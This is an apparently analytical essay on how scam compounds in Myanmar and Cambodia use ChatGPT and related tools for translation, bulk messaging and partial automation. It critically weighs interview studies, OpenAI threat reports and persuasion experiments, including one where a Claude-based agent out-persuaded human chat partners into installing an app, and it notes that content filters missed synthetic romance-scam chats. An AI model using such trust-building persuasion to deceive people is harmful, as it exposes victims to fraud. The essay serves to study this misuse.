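The evidence that AI adds to the fraud is strongest for translation. Translation was the main use in both February 2025 clusters and in Wrong Number, and the Poipet network was still using ChatGPT to translate in 2026.

Gressel and colleagues' interviews support the same conclusion. They interviewed 145 insiders, including 115 low-level scammers, most of whom had survived trafficking, and 30 people in more senior or specialized jobs. All 34 they asked about AI said they used ChatGPT daily. They routinely used it to translate, polish the tone of a message, and draft replies from the chat history. One insider who spoke no English rated ChatGPT well above Google Translate because it could write in different emotional tones.

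The 34 interviewees are not a random sample, since the researchers found them through anti-trafficking groups, survivor networks and existing contacts. Even in a random sample, 34 unanimous answers would be compatible with almost one in ten insiders not using ChatGPT. But it would be very surprising if daily use were rare.

ChatGPT can also give scammers local knowledge. Duncan Okindo, the Kenyan who described his bosses' day-by-day scripts to Reuters, posed as a Texas cattle rancher or an Alabama soybean producer when he approached American real estate agents. ChatGPT helped him use local expressions, he said in Insurance Journal. When an agent asked about cryptocurrency or the housing market in an American town, he pasted the question into the chatbot and used the answer.

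How much ChatGPT adds to the fraud depends on what the workers would have used instead. *Deceptive by Design* (2026), an investigation by the security nonprofit C4ADS with the Associated Press, examined software that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines used. One program, KT Smart Translation, offers ChatGPT, Google Translate, DeepL and the South Korean service Papago, which together cover more than 100 languages. A gang that lost access to ChatGPT could switch to one of the others and keep working, perhaps with stiffer messages. Chatbots therefore add less to the fraud than machine translation as a whole does.

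C4ADS probably overstated the change when it concluded that scam operators can now recruit workers regardless of their language skills. UNODC found recruiters advertising for speakers of German, Polish and Norwegian, which suggests that translation software has not made those skills worthless. Recruiters may want people who can talk on the phone or notice when a translation sounds wrong.

### Output per worker

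AI probably lets each worker handle more targets, but the evidence is mostly testimony. One of the Burmese men Reuters interviewed is a rare witness to the work before and after ChatGPT. A gang forced him to work as a scammer in 2022, and he said the chatbot's release that year transformed his job by letting him woo dozens of people at once with AI-generated poems and flirtatious messages. He spoke anonymously, and the article doesn't give the number he handled before.

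AP's *US tech powers global scam industry* (2026) has larger numbers. According to records that Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil smuggled out of his compound in Myanmar, he targeted some 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in one month, or about 1,600 a day if he worked every day. He said he typically chatted with more than 100 people in a shift, so unless the real number was far higher, most of the 50,000 presumably received little more than an opening message.

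Sending the same greeting to 1,600 people a day requires automation, but not a language model. The other product C4ADS examined, a suite called 007TG, combined ordinary automation with AI. Users could send bulk messages, run accounts on 15 platforms from one screen, and track each target as a sales team tracks customers. The AI features included automated replies and suggested follow-ups. KT also had a role-playing chatbot, powered by OpenAI's GPT-4, that could help a worker pass as an expert in some profession.

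007TG also had a program for managers that took screenshots of employees' desktops and was advertised as producing AI-generated reports on their behavior. C4ADS noted that such software could help overseers control trafficked workers, so some of the benefit of AI may go to the people running the compound rather than to the workers typing the messages.

C4ADS worked from marketing material and source code, which show what the software can do but not how often scammers used each feature. The software also has legitimate uses, as AP noted. TRM Labs, a cryptocurrency analytics firm, found that scammers who bought these tools took in tens of millions of dollars, but they might have earned much of that with ordinary bulk messaging and translation.

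More output per worker also does not guarantee more stolen money, and OpenAI's point about distribution is most convincing here. A worker who can chat with twice as many people will earn twice as much only if the gang can find twice as many people who might pay.

### Persuasion

Gressel and colleagues tested whether an AI could build trust as well as a person, in an experiment modeled on the middle part of a romance-baiting scam. They told volunteers they would chat with two people on WhatsApp over seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One of the two partners was actually an AI agent, which ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The conversations were friendly rather than romantic, and on the last day each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

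Of the 22 people who finished, 10 (46%) installed the AI's app and 4 (18%) installed the human's. Participants also reported more emotional trust in the AI and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages.

A gap of six people could be due to chance. Everyone received both requests, so the useful comparison is between those who agreed only to the AI's request and those who agreed only to the human's. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, the split is 6 to 0, and an exact test gives about a 3% chance of a split at least that lopsided if the two partners were equally persuasive. If one of the four refused the AI, the split is 7 to 1 and the chance rises to about 7%, above the usual 5% cutoff. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant but do not report the split. The evidence for a difference in overall trust scores is stronger (p = 0.007), but those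 scores come from survey answers rather than actions.

Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, which the researchers attributed to lack of time or interest. If all ten had stayed and refused both requests, the rates would fall to 31% and 13%, so dropouts alone are unlikely to explain the gap.

A bigger problem is that the AI's human opponents were university staff with six hours of training who chatted as part of their regular jobs. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice and, if they are forced to work, a desperate motive to succeed.

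The requests also differed, because the AI recommended a productivity app, which it began mentioning on the fifth day, while the human recommended a puzzle app. Both partners introduced themselves as part of the study team, which probably made their requests seem safer than a stranger's, and nobody risked any money.

Some limitations may have made the AI look less dangerous than it is. The models date from early 2025 or before, and most participants had university degrees, so they may have been harder to fool than many scam targets. In a separate test, commercial content filters failed to flag synthetic romance-baiting chats as fraud, mainly because the messages looked friendly.

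Newer models have been more persuasive than more skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a British firm that had spent seven years fundraising for Save the Children. Participants had a text conversation of about ten minutes, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Almost 2,900 people took part, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

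But giving part of a £1 bonus to a famous charity is very different from moving savings into a stranger's trading app. The participants had just received the pound, the charity was real, and the researchers paid them for their time. A fraud victim often has weeks to consult a friend or search for the platform's name.

The effect also faded. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers detectably influenced how much they gave. That would matter less to a scammer, who only needs the target to stay convinced until the money arrives.

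A better reason to doubt that the AI's whole advantage would carry over to fraud is that it won with long, fast messages. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on political opinions, its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second. When the researchers limited it to about 55 words and added a delay of a minute and a half, it did no better than coached expert debaters. A scammer posing as a young woman on LINE also has to write at a human length and speed. Gressel and colleagues' agent beat its human rivals with short messages, but those rivals were amateurs.

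On the other hand, participants in the opinion experiments were bad at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones and were about equally persuaded by both, which would help a scammer. Current models are very persuasive in text, but no study has shown that they can get more money out of people than an experienced scam worker can.

### Labor cost and automation

In one Myanmar division of about 300 people, Gressel and colleagues found that 87% of the staff did the early conversational work of finding targets and winning their trust. The rest managed the operation, took the victims' money, laundered it, and ran the technical systems. If a model could do all of the early work, the division could in principle shrink to about 40 people.

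That is an extreme case, based on a single division. The workers who chat may also set up social media accounts or appear in video calls, which a text model cannot do by itself. Insiders also considered the final stage, which senior staff handle, too important to automate.

None of the insiders described a fully automated scam. They said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labor was still cheaper than paid access to a model. Gressel and colleagues published no figures for this comparison, but Okindo's report that many workers used the free version of ChatGPT makes it more plausible. A gang that already gets free translation and ready-made replies has less reason to pay for a system that replaces the worker. However, the insiders were describing 2024 and 2025, and Gressel and colleagues expected cost to become less of an obstacle as prices fell.

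Cambodia's crackdown could push the gangs to automate, because an automated operation has no crowded dormitory for the police to raid. But the raids also left thousands of trained scam workers looking for jobs, which may keep labor cheap and reduce the incentive to automate.

The clearest move toward automation is a scam that OpenAI named "Date Bait" and reported in February 2026. It very likely came from Cambodia and combined a romance scam with a task scam. The scammers advertised a fake dating and escort service to Indonesian men on social media. The advertisements linked to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist, asked each man what kind of woman and relationship he wanted, and then sent him to Telegram.

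Human workers continued the conversation using ChatGPT and automated messages. A "mentor" then used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing the target to complete a series of "missions", each requiring a larger payment. The scammers also had ChatGPT produce daily reports listing how much they hoped to take from each target at the end.

The Date Bait network copied text in and out of ChatGPT by hand, but it also had access to the API, a paid service that lets software send text directly to a model. So at least one gang found some automation worth paying for. It still employed people, including Indonesian speakers, and used ChatGPT to translate between them and their Chinese-speaking supervisors.

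OpenAI judged that the network was likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month. The scammers' messages suggested they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. One letter to a victim demanded 20.5 million rupiah, which OpenAI converted to $12,000, but it was worth about $1,200 at the exchange rate of the time.

The smaller sum of $1,200 may help explain why this gang automated. A gang can more easily justify weeks of a worker's time for the $60,000 or more that the average romance scam victim in Fukuoka lost. If so, automation may spread first in quick scams that take small sums, though a single letter is weak evidence for that.

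Date Bait has not obviously started a trend. The Poipet network that OpenAI described five months later used ChatGPT for translation, fake personas and office work, and was still advertising for human "chatters". In June 2026, AP reported that many cybersecurity experts feared fully automated scams would soon become common, not that they already were. But a gang that had automated most of its work would be hard to spot with the methods used so far, because it would have few workers who could escape and describe it, and OpenAI would not see its chats if it used another company's model.
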